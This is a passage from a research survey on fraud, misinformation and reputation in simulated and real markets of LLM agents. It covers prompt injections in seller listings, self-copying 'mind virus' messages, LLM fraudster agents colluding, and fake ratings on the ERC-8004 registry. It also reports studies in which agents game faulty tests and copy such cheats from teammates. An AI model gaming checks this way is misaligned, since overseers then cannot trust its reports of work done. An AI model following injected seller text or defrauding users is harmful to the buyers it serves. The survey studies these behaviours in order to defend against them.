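Karten and colleagues also gave 20 models a combined score from 0 to 1, and a model's size did not predict its score. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, higher than the larger Gemma 3 27B at 0.35. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, which both have 405 billion parameters, scored 0.72 and 0.18. The trained 9B model came first with 0.79, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT 5.4 at 0.38.

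These scores are weak evidence of which models detect fraud well, because fraud accounts for only a quarter of the total. The other three quarters measure price stability, market survival and profit, and draw on a second simulation in which five firms sell the same product and can bankrupt one another by undercutting. In one version, none of the firms running Sonnet went bankrupt, compared with 67% of those running GPT 5.4. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two models' scores, since both let through more fraud than Gemini in the car market. The trained model also had an advantage, because its training rewarded much of what the score measures.

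### False claims in sellers' descriptions

Ratings and past purchases gave the car buyers some evidence about sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested buyers that had neither. In its simulated markets, an LLM agent represents each of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The purchase is worth twice the usual price if it meets every requirement and nothing otherwise.

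Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake customer praise, made-up scare stories about competitors, and prompt injections. The effect depended heavily on which model the buyer ran on.

| Buyer's model | Response to manipulative descriptions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect, except from the stronger prompt injection |
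| GPT-4o | Prompt injection often diverted all payments, and other tactics also had some effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | The same, with invented awards and praise especially effective |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, also paid manipulative businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

The strong results for Sonnet 4.5 don't show that it can recognise a false credential, because awards didn't affect a meal's value in this market and buyers did well to ignore them all, true or false. Credentials matter more to the pump maker in the earlier example, which needs a certified technical translator. Its buyer agent would have to tell true credentials from false ones, because it would miss qualified sellers if it ignored every credential and be easy to cheat if it believed every one.

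### Taking the first offer

Buyers in Magentic Marketplace also accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o reached 100% in some conditions, and so did Sonnet 4.5, which was the best at resisting manipulation. GPT-4.1 compared proposals the most, but when choosing among contractors it still took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13% of the time.

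The businesses in this test seem to have been identical, and if so, buyers lost nothing by accepting the first proposal. In a real market they could lose a lot, because cheats can usually answer faster. An honest translator has to check that a human reviewer is free before quoting a price, while a seller that plans to skip the review can reply at once. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a cheat might gain more by replying quickly than by lying more convincingly.

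Giving buyers more choice made their decisions worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a poor proposal more likely to arrive first.

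The first price also matters when agents haggle. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the first offer influenced agents on the other side of the market, although the rules did not require them to stay near it. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices. Final prices were lower on average when the buyer named a price first, and an operator could easily tell its agent to do this.

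### What buyers pay for a good rating

Buyer agents differ in how easily a seller can exploit them, even when the listing is simple. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between hotels in New York. Five small models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered, so a seller could win their business by paying for the top position.

The other models mostly responded to price and quality, but differed widely in how they weighed the two. Kireyev estimated that when a room costs about $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222 more and GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $500 more. The amounts depend on how the question is presented, but the models stayed in the same order when Kireyev changed the format.

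A fake point on the review scale would therefore be worth almost five times as much against Nano as against the full model. Kireyev also found that the models that responded to price and quality valued quality more than human hotel guests do, as far as studies of those guests suggest, so fake reviews may be more profitable when LLM agents do the booking. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation between shopping agents and reported that their preferences can shift when a provider upgrades its model. An upgrade could make a listing that a fraudster had tuned to the old model less effective, but it could also make a careful buyer easier to fool without its operator noticing.

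### Newer models that stop searching too soon

The buyers in Magentic Marketplace ran on models from 2025 or earlier. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) tested newer models on nine imitation shopping sites, in tasks where exactly one product was best for the user. The sites steered buyers towards other products through sponsored positions, search rankings, late disclosure of costs and similar methods, but stated no false facts. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it.

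In one of their experiments, they moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. In its usual position, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The agents had been able to see that the product was inferior, but moving it changed most of their decisions.

Better models and more reasoning helped buyers resist steering. On the general shopping site, with steering and low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. High effort raised Sol's rate to 90%. These gains disappeared when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products on 88 pages. Even with high effort, Sol bought the best product 90% of the time without steering but never with it, and it didn't go past the first page in any of the 50 failed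 runs.

Li and colleagues then compared two remedies. One added instructions to keep to the user's stated wishes, search widely and check before buying. The other built these steps into the software around the model. This software had the agent write down the user's requirements at the start and gave it a tool for checking whether its search was complete. The table shows how often agents bought the best product despite steering.

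| Model and catalogue | No remedy | Added instructions | Built-in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, about 70 products | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,112 products | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Purchases took 2.6 times as long with the built-in steps as with no remedy. Agents given the added instructions worked almost as long, so extra effort alone can't explain why the built-in steps achieved more. This suggests that sceptical instructions like those in Agent Bazaar may also achieve less than a fixed checking procedure would, though nobody has made that comparison for fraud.

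### Inspections that repeat the seller's claim

Li and colleagues' agents could find the truth by looking for it, because every fact on the sites was correct. But a buyer facing a dishonest seller may check carefully and learn nothing. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a simulated market for second-hand goods, with 100 agents that can each buy and sell. For a simulated week, 20 of them had instructions to get money from the others, for example by listing goods they didn't own or overstating an item's condition.

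When these agents were sellers, 33% of the deals they agreed went through with an unavailable or misdescribed item, compared with 15% under ordinary instructions. For GPT-5.4 the share rose from 14% to 55%, while for the newer GPT-5.5 it rose only from 13% to 16%. Traders completed 83% of agreed deals when the 20 agents had instructions to cheat, only slightly below the 86% they completed when the agents didn't.

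The buyers had almost no way to discover the fraud, so these figures are weak evidence that they were gullible. A buyer who met the seller in person could inspect the item, but the inspection only returned a quality value stored with the listing. All but 39 of the 16,396 inspections matched the condition the seller had advertised. During the weeks of cheating, inspections showed worse quality than advertised in 38 deals, and buyers cancelled 31 of them.

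Wang, Shi and colleagues also recalculated the results assuming that every inspection revealed the truth and buyers refused bad items. Average weekly earnings had originally risen from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33 under instructions to cheat. In the recalculation, they rose only from $17.65 to $18.18. Real buyers might not refuse every bad item, but the 31 cancellations suggest that most would. Reliable inspections would probably help more against this kind of fraud than more suspicious buyers would.

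### Buying, passing or asking

Many agent services have no reliable inspection, so a buyer must sometimes decide whether to buy from a seller it knows nothing about. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 models on this decision. In one scenario, a seller with no ratings offered a suitable product at a normal price. Gemini 3.1 Pro never went ahead on its own, two Gemini 2.5 models did so 23% and 27% of the time, and some models did so 93% to 100% of the time. The instructions encouraged going ahead by telling agents that the user didn't want to be contacted unless necessary. If most buyers refused all unrated sellers, they would shut out honest newcomers, but if most accepted them all, they would invite whitewashing.

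An agent can also ask its operator before it buys. Shimizu and colleagues had fifteen people play the customer in a range of cases and choose how far the agent could go on its own. Most answers were that it should ask first. But people disagreed about when it should ask, and an agent that asks about every purchase saves its operator little work. Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple program could learn a person's preferences from 30 to 40 of their answers and then predict about 79% of the rest. The program did better than any combination of model and instructions they tested, but what it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels.

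Asking the operator makes sense for the $28 pump manual, where a mistake could damage a machine, but not for a 26-cent data request. An operator could instead set a small budget for unrated sellers and let the agent spend it without asking. This would limit the operator's losses and still give honest newcomers a few first customers, though a cheat with many names could collect a little from each operator's budget.

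## Experiments on how false information and cheating spread between agents

A buyer that knows nothing about a seller can ask other agents, but their answers may all come from one mistaken or dishonest source. Agents repeat what they hear, store it in memory and write it into documents that other agents read, so a single bad participant can mislead buyers it never deals with. Experiments since 2024 have measured how false claims spread between agents, and more recent ones have measured how methods of cheating spread.

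### Five reports from one source

Suppose the pump maker's buyer agent wants to know whether a translator really uses human reviewers, and starts with even odds. A past customer who has seen a reviewer's marked-up draft says it does. If such a report is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If five customers with separate evidence say the same, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

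Suppose that only the first customer had any evidence that the translator uses human reviewers. A second agent read the customer's report and repeated it in a review. A third summarised both in a shared guide to translators, a fourth saved the guide to its memory, and a fifth heard the claim from the fourth. All five sincerely repeat the claim to the buyer, who has then received the same piece of evidence five times.

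| What lies behind the five reports | Correct odds | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five customers with separate evidence | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Two such customers | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One such customer | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Only the seller's own claim | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The last row assumes that a seller would claim to have reviewers whether or not it had any, so the claim is no evidence that it has them.

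When all the reports come from one source, a buyer that treats them as independent thinks it has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, but the true chance is 25%. If an unreviewed manual would cause $1,000 of damage, the buyer expects to lose about $4 when it should expect to lose $250, so it would refuse to pay $50 for a check that is well worth the price.

Giving less weight to dishonest witnesses doesn't solve this, because all five are honest. Beta reputation would score the translator at 0.86 after five good reports, compared with 0.67 after one. Ev-Trust averages neighbours' reports, so repetition alone can't raise the score, but copies can still outweigh a report that disagrees. If five fully trusted neighbours pass on a score of 0.9 from one source, and a sixth was cheated and reports 0.1, the average is 0.77. Counting each source once would give 0.5, but the buyer would have to know where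 every witness got its information. An agent that finds a claim in its own memory may have no record of the source.

### False facts in a group chat

An early test used small open models that are now far out of date. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) put five agents in a chat room to discuss a fact for three rounds. They had trained one agent to support its statements with detailed evidence and altered its internal parameters so that it held one false belief, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. This agent's instructions were as harmless as the other agents', and it spread the falsehood because, judging by its answers, it believed it.

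The unaltered models gave the false answer in at most 1.5% of cases on their own and in 38% to 51% after the chat. One of them, Vicuna 7B, accepted 48% of false answers when it saw only the claim and 87% when the claim came with invented evidence. The falsehood spread less in larger groups, appearing in 42% of Vicuna's answers with four honest agents in the chat and 29% with nine.

Ju and colleagues then saved the conversations in a searchable store and questioned the honest agents again without showing them the chat. The agents could look up either the most relevant excerpt or the ten most relevant.

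| Model | False answers after the chat | With one stored excerpt | With ten stored excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 27.0% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.4% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 38.5% | 50.7% |

So the false belief persisted after the conversation ended. Two of the three models also held it more often when they read more excerpts, as we would expect if they treated repetition as confirmation. But ten excerpts are more likely than one to include the relevant conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

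These models were easy to mislead. Without help, they answered only 33% to 51% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer of their own to compare with the false claim.

### Misinformation among newer models

Better models still pass on falsehoods when each agent sees only part of the evidence. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents running GPT-4.1 discussed news articles, and each agent could read all the others' messages. One malicious agent received false information that GPT-5 had written based on the article, while each of the other agents received a true part of the article. After the discussion, 58.9% of the group's final outputs contained the falsehood, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions.

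GPT-4.1 recognised every one of these falsehoods when it had the whole article. The honest agents together held evidence that might have exposed the lie, but they lost much of it as they talked. Only 46.5% of the critical facts survived three rounds even without a malicious agent, and only 19.3% survived with one. A buyer that relies on a group's summary may therefore miss an important first-hand complaint.

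False information can spread between agents even when none of them lies. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests debates between three or five agents in which some receive a false passage as "extra information" and then argue in good faith. Earlier work surveyed in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found that agents exposed to misinformation may keep it and relay it even when no participant is malicious, and that false testimony can persist among honest agents after the deceiver has left. The experiment in *False Belief Dissemination* is the closest to the translator example. Its agents keep private memories and also publish articles to a shared web that others can search, so an agent can publish a rumour and later find it in another agent's article.

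Agents can also distort a true story as they pass it on. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) gave 21 agents different personas, including a sensationalist news agency and a brand collaborator, and had them pass on news from ten subject areas. Every persona's average reached at least "lie" on a scale from factual error through lie to propaganda, and eight reached "propaganda". Many of these personas encourage exaggeration, so the result is better evidence about the effect of instructions than about ordinary retelling. But operators in a market also choose their agents' instructions, and some will want enthusiastic agents.

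### Claims that ask to be copied

Some messages spread because they tell the reader to pass them on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, produced such messages by having an LLM repeatedly rewrite the ones that spread best. They then placed one "infected" agent, which could only send private messages, in a team of six working on a coding project. They counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the new idea.

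Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A message calling for AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Most messages did not spread far when the infected agent could contact only one teammate, which then had to infect the others.

To imitate a larger network, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of brief meetings between pairs of agents. They wiped each conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in files. If each meeting has a 20% chance of passing the idea on, an agent that has the idea and meets more than five new agents passes it to more than one on average, and the idea spreads. Some messages lasted for ten consecutive meetings, though their content often changed. One began as praise for the American technology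 industry and ended as advice about the agents' Linux servers.

This drift makes it hard to spread an exact message, but it also hides the common source, because five retellings in different words look more like independent reports than five identical ones do.

Adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited. However, a false claim about a translator doesn't have to include a request to copy it, so a buyer with the same warning might still believe and repeat it.

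### Cheating learned from teammates

Agents can pick up methods, as well as beliefs, from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which an agent submitted work. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

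Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, which showed whether the system had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw cheating code that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When the team's instructions didn't include it, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

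Accepted cheats seem to spread both because they show agents how to pass the test and because they suggest that the system allows them. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat that had no label and came with no statement about what the system accepts. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer decided what to accept, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

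Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, no agent copied the planted agent in 3,055 submissions. How fast cheating spreads evidently depends heavily on the task, and two tasks are too few to estimate a typical rate.

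How often agents cheated also depended on the model. After seeing one accepted cheat, 86% of the agents running GPT-4.1 cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra did, up from 17%. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied such tricks far more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

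Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the system had already accepted it. The location of the warning also mattered, since a note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the shared record had almost no effect.

### How far a market resembles a team

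Vaid's agents had more opportunity to copy cheating methods than a seller in an open market does, because the record showed them working code for the exact problem they were trying to solve. A fraudulent translator's public record shows its ratings and perhaps its payments, but not that it skipped the human review, so rivals have to guess how it can charge only $12. Methods could still reach strangers through forums or public directories of add-ons for agents, where some harmful add-ons have been found.

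Vaid's agents were also more alike than sellers with different owners would be. In 14 of the 17 experiments they all ran the same model, so whatever persuaded one was likely to persuade the next. Their cheating had no obvious victim. They gamed a faulty test, and a model that does this might still refuse to charge a customer for work it hasn't done.

Approval probably does play the same role in markets. A market also marks some work as accepted, by releasing a payment or showing five stars, often before anyone has found the fraud. A seller that sees a rival's false listing with a 4.9 rating has much the same information as an agent reading an accepted cheat. Wang and colleagues assume in Ev-Trust that sellers imitate whatever earns most, including fraud. Vaid's agents copied cheating with no money at stake, which suggests that fraud might also spread for reasons other than profit.

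Two of the results would be useful to market operators. Allowing time for complaints before publishing a good rating would avoid approving a fraud that others can see. When a fraud comes to light, publicly cancelling the rating should help, but a full account of how the seller did it could teach others the method. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the cheats from spreading.

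### Groups that defraud together

In the examples so far, agents that gave false information either believed what they said or acted alone. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied fraudsters who work as a group. The researchers simulated a social platform with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all LLM agents, and used 28 kinds of online fraud, from fake investments to invented debts. The fraudsters posted publicly, moved likely victims into private chats and asked them for money. The ordinary users ran on Qwen 2.5 32B and had instructions to act like people of various ages and personalities.

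The fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the users when they could talk to each other privately and 17% when they could not. Their cooperation left traces that a platform could look for. About 15% of their posts received a supportive comment from an accomplice, and two or more fraudsters privately contacted 41% of their targets. A target faces the same problem as with the five reports, except that here the source arranged the repetition.

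Most other models were much less successful as fraudsters, though almost none refused the task. GPT-4o defrauded 4% of users and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 17%. The victims' model mattered just as much. When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-V3, 11% of users running on Qwen 2.5 32B lost money, compared with 4% of those on the 72B version and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3. Buyers that use current models may therefore be much harder to defraud than these results suggest, unless the fraudsters' models have also improved.

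Ren and colleagues also report that fraud falls as the share of fraudsters shrinks. The number of victims gives a less comforting picture.

| Fraudsters and ordinary users | Share defrauded | Number defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 12.0% | 12 |
| 10 and 200 | 7.5% | 15 |
| 10 and 500 | 1.4% | 7 |

When the number of users doubled from 100 to 200, each user was less likely to be defrauded, but the total number of victims rose slightly. The total fell only in the largest group, perhaps because each of the fraudsters' posts reached a smaller share of the platform.

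Of the three defences Ren and colleagues tried, warning labels on suspicious posts and chats helped least, reducing the share of users defrauded from 15% to 10%. The fraudsters' success rate in private chats rose slightly, from 45.8% to 50.0%, which they interpret as a sign that the fraudsters adapted, but it could also be chance. Their results for essentially the same market without any defence range from 11% to 18% of users defrauded, so small differences are weak evidence.

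The other two had effects too large to explain that way. An LLM that monitored public posts and banned suspicious accounts reduced the share of victims from 15% to 3%. It caught about three quarters of the fraudsters and banned no honest users. Asking users to warn each other about fraud reduced the share to 2%, and worked almost as well when only half of them took part. But the simulation gave banned fraudsters no way to return under a new name and did not instruct fraudsters to post false warnings about honest users, and an open market would have to expect both.

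### Scoring each message

A buyer could also check every message before its model acts on it. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) do this in *To trust or not to trust* by measuring a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word of the input influences the next word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, computes these weights in 32 parallel units per layer, called heads. The researchers found that the heads react differently to trustworthy and untrustworthy messages.

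The method runs the message through Llama and averages each head's attention to it, which gives 32 numbers. Six simple statistical models use these numbers to estimate the probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any probability exceeds its limit, the system blocks the message. Scoring a message takes about 0.4 seconds. The sender can use any model, so a buyer could apply the method to messages from strangers.

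He and colleagues tested the filter on small teams of agents that answered questions or wrote code while an attacker tampered with their messages. It caught 77% to 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages from questions the team had answered correctly. Asking an LLM to rate the messages instead caught 50% to 68%. In one test with physics questions, an attack that inserted errors raised the team's share of wrong answers from 40% to 75%, and the filter reduced it to 49%.

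Factual accuracy, the score that matters most for fraud, is the weakest of the six. It caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 messages were false, it would flag about 46 of them along with 314 that were fine. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a second model that can search the web. A search might show that a quoted standard doesn't exist, but it can't show whether anyone reviewed a manual. The other five scores, like Ev-Trust's relevance check, would miss a fluent lie on the right topic.

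The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent that has more than 80% of its messages flagged as bad over the last 20 queries. This caught every attacker in the tests and no honest agent, but those attackers tampered constantly. If the filter catches 85% of bad messages and wrongly flags 8% of good ones, an agent that lies in half its messages would have about 47% of them flagged, and would stay. He et al. discuss attackers that first behave well to gain trust, but didn't test any. The filter also doesn't compare messages with each other, so if one falsehood gets through, it probably will again when honest agents repeat it.

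### Scores that agents fail to use

Correctly judging whom to trust helps an agent only if it acts on that judgement. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents negotiate over a project in a series of 20 games. A deal needs four votes, and one agent secretly wants every game to end without a deal. After each game, the agents score each other using beta reputation, a fixed list of criteria or criteria of their own. They remember only these scores in the next game.

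The agents soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth game, 82.5% to 100% of their assessments gave it the lowest trust. But seeing these scores did not significantly increase the share of games that ended in a deal. To find out why, the researchers replayed games with the same scores and told the agents how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows how often games with Grok 4.1 Fast ended in a deal when the group included one tough but honest negotiator. Without any scores, 45.5% did.

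| How agents formed the scores | Scores alone | Same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Agents' own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The instructions alone weren't enough. They produced deals in 55.5% of games when scores were random and in 49% when every score was fixed at 0.5.

In many of the failed games, an honest party voted against a deal it could have accepted because it wanted better terms. It usually knew that the saboteur would vote no, but almost never noticed that this made its own vote decisive. In the group with two tough negotiators, about 90% of the failed games between agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash included such a vote. Gemini's scores were also more accurate than Grok's, but it gained less from them.

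The instructions had a clear effect only on Grok, and only in the group with one tough negotiator. In the group with two, the gains from the same scores were 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Several other models were unsuitable for the comparison because they reached a deal in nearly every game anyway or often accepted terms worse than no deal.

The same five parties also met 20 times under fixed names and couldn't exclude the one they distrusted. A buyer in an open market can usually go to another seller, so it may need less skill to use a score well. It still has to decide how a score of 0.6 should affect its response to a $12 offer. An operator could set a rule for this in the agent's instructions, such as allowing payment in advance only above 0.8 and requiring escrow below that.

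## What a live agent registry shows about identities and ratings

An operator who sets such a rule needs a score to apply it to. Since January 2026, agents have been able to look for one through ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating agents on Ethereum and other blockchains. Anyone can register an agent there, and almost anyone can rate it. Every entry is public, so researchers could study real registrations and ratings instead of relying on theory and simulations. They found that few of the registered agents were usable, and they found little evidence that the ratings came from real dealings.

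### Three registries and one rule

ERC-8004 consists of three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain. The identity registry gives every agent a number and a token that represents ownership of the agent. The token can link to a registration file where the owner describes the agent and lists its services. Owners can transfer the token, and the ratings stay with the agent's number, so a cheat could buy an agent that already has good ratings.

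The reputation registry stores each rating as a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file that may contain evidence of a payment or a task. A reviewer can withdraw a rating but can't erase it. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the seller gave a refund. The registry has no official overall score. It will average the ratings from any list of reviewers a buyer supplies, or the buyer can do its own calculation.

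The validation registry is for checks by third parties, who might repeat an agent's job or verify a cryptographic proof of how the agent did it. Such checks could help reveal hidden quality, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working version of the registry on the three blockchains it studied. Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves the registry out because it held almost no data.

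Under the one rule that protects the ratings, the program rejects any rating from the address of the agent's owner or from an address the owner has authorised to manage the agent. An address is a blockchain account, and a person can have any number of them. So, as Douceur's argument predicts, the rule doesn't stop owners from rating their own agents. The owner of a translation agent, for example, can open a second account, move a few cents into it and give the agent 100 out of 100.

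The first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), was stricter. It required reviewers to register. It also required a seller that accepted a buyer's task to give that buyer permission to rate it, which the seller could not revoke. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a participant who seems to be one of the designers explained that sellers would otherwise revoke permission after every bad review. A second draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, let unregistered reviewers rate agents but still required the seller's permission. It warned that this requirement "only partially mitigates spam", since a seller can give permission to its own fake customers.

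The January version also stopped requiring a seller's permission to leave a review, as the code in ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* shows. Sellers can therefore no longer choose who reviews them, but strangers can now give a bad rating to a seller they have never dealt with.

### Most registrations offer no service

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the registry's launch on each blockchain until 13 May 2026. The dataset contains more than 170,000 registrations and 150,000 ratings.

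| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

These percentages count services declared in a file, whether or not they respond, although Xiong and colleagues call the listed services "live" in their summary. The share of agents that a buyer could hire may be even lower, as it was in the Coinbase catalogue that Ling and colleagues tested.

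Many of the registrations look like placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. Most agents on BSC have a valid file, but about 49,000 agents, almost all of them on BSC, share the same description of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation".

Bulk registration isn't necessarily suspicious. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, as one would expect of a platform that registers agents for its users. Buyers can also skip empty entries easily by checking whether the link leads to a file. But 11,800 of the rated agents on Base (41%) had no link to a file at the end of the study, so it is hard to tell what their reviewers were rating.

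### Ratings without evidence of a dealing

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included no record of a payment or task to show that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. ERC-8004 makes this evidence optional, so some of these reviewers may still have dealt with the agents they rated.

Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone by x402's usual method, a signed transfer of the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% of them had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test counts a payment to any seller, so some of these reviewers may never have paid the seller they rated. But it misses reviewers who paid by other means or from a different account, and those who used a free service.

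A rating can be accurate and useful even if no purchase took place. RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026) describes a service that checks each week whether agents' web addresses respond, and posts a rating for those that do. Such a rating shows that the seller's server is running, but someone buying a translation wants to know much more than that.

### The same label on different scales

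The second draft of the standard limited every score to between 0 and 100. The January version accepts almost any number, positive or negative, so that reviewers can record different kinds of facts. ChaosChain's examples include a rating of 87 out of 100, a trading loss of 3.2%, revenue of $560 and a response time of 560 milliseconds. A buyer may want to know all of these, but their average would be meaningless, and it would favour slow agents because a longer response time is a larger number.

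Filtering by label solves only part of the problem. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings on Ethereum with the label "review". The median was 4, but at least a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were evidently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. The label "reachable" is meant for yes-or-no ratings, recorded as 1 or 0, but at least one rating with that label was 65.

Suppose every reviewer of one translator gives it 4 out of 5, and every reviewer of another gives it 60 out of 100. Software that reads all scores as percentages will compare 4 with 60 and choose the second translator, although the first was rated higher. This can happen even when all the reviewers are honest and agree about what good work is.

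A seller can also exploit the mixture of labels without anyone lying about quality. On Base, 732 ratings with the label "revenues" averaged about 1,640. If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, and somebody adds a true report that it has earned $1,640, its average over all labels rises to 222.

Websites that display the ratings have started to set their own rules. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* advises catalogues to convert stars to a 100-point scale, so that one star becomes 20. Quicknode's explorer (2026) counts only values from 0 to 100 under labels on an approved list. This filter removes the revenue figures, but a rating of 4 out of 5 under an approved label would still count as 4 out of 100. Reviewers or the registry would have to state the scale to fix that.

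Ratings of the same agent also differ between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated. The BSC scores are so close together that they could hardly correlate with anything, and they would give a buyer little help in choosing between these agents.

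### Averages and medians

Suppose a translator has ten ratings: 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 80, 82, 85, 88 and 90. Their average is 80, but buyers want at least 90. If the translator adds ten false ratings of 100, the total becomes 800 + 1,000 = 1,800, and the average of the 20 ratings is exactly 90. In general, an agent with n ratings that average m needs this many ratings of 100 to reach a target t:

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

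With 100 honest ratings instead of ten, the translator would need 100 false ones. A long record therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

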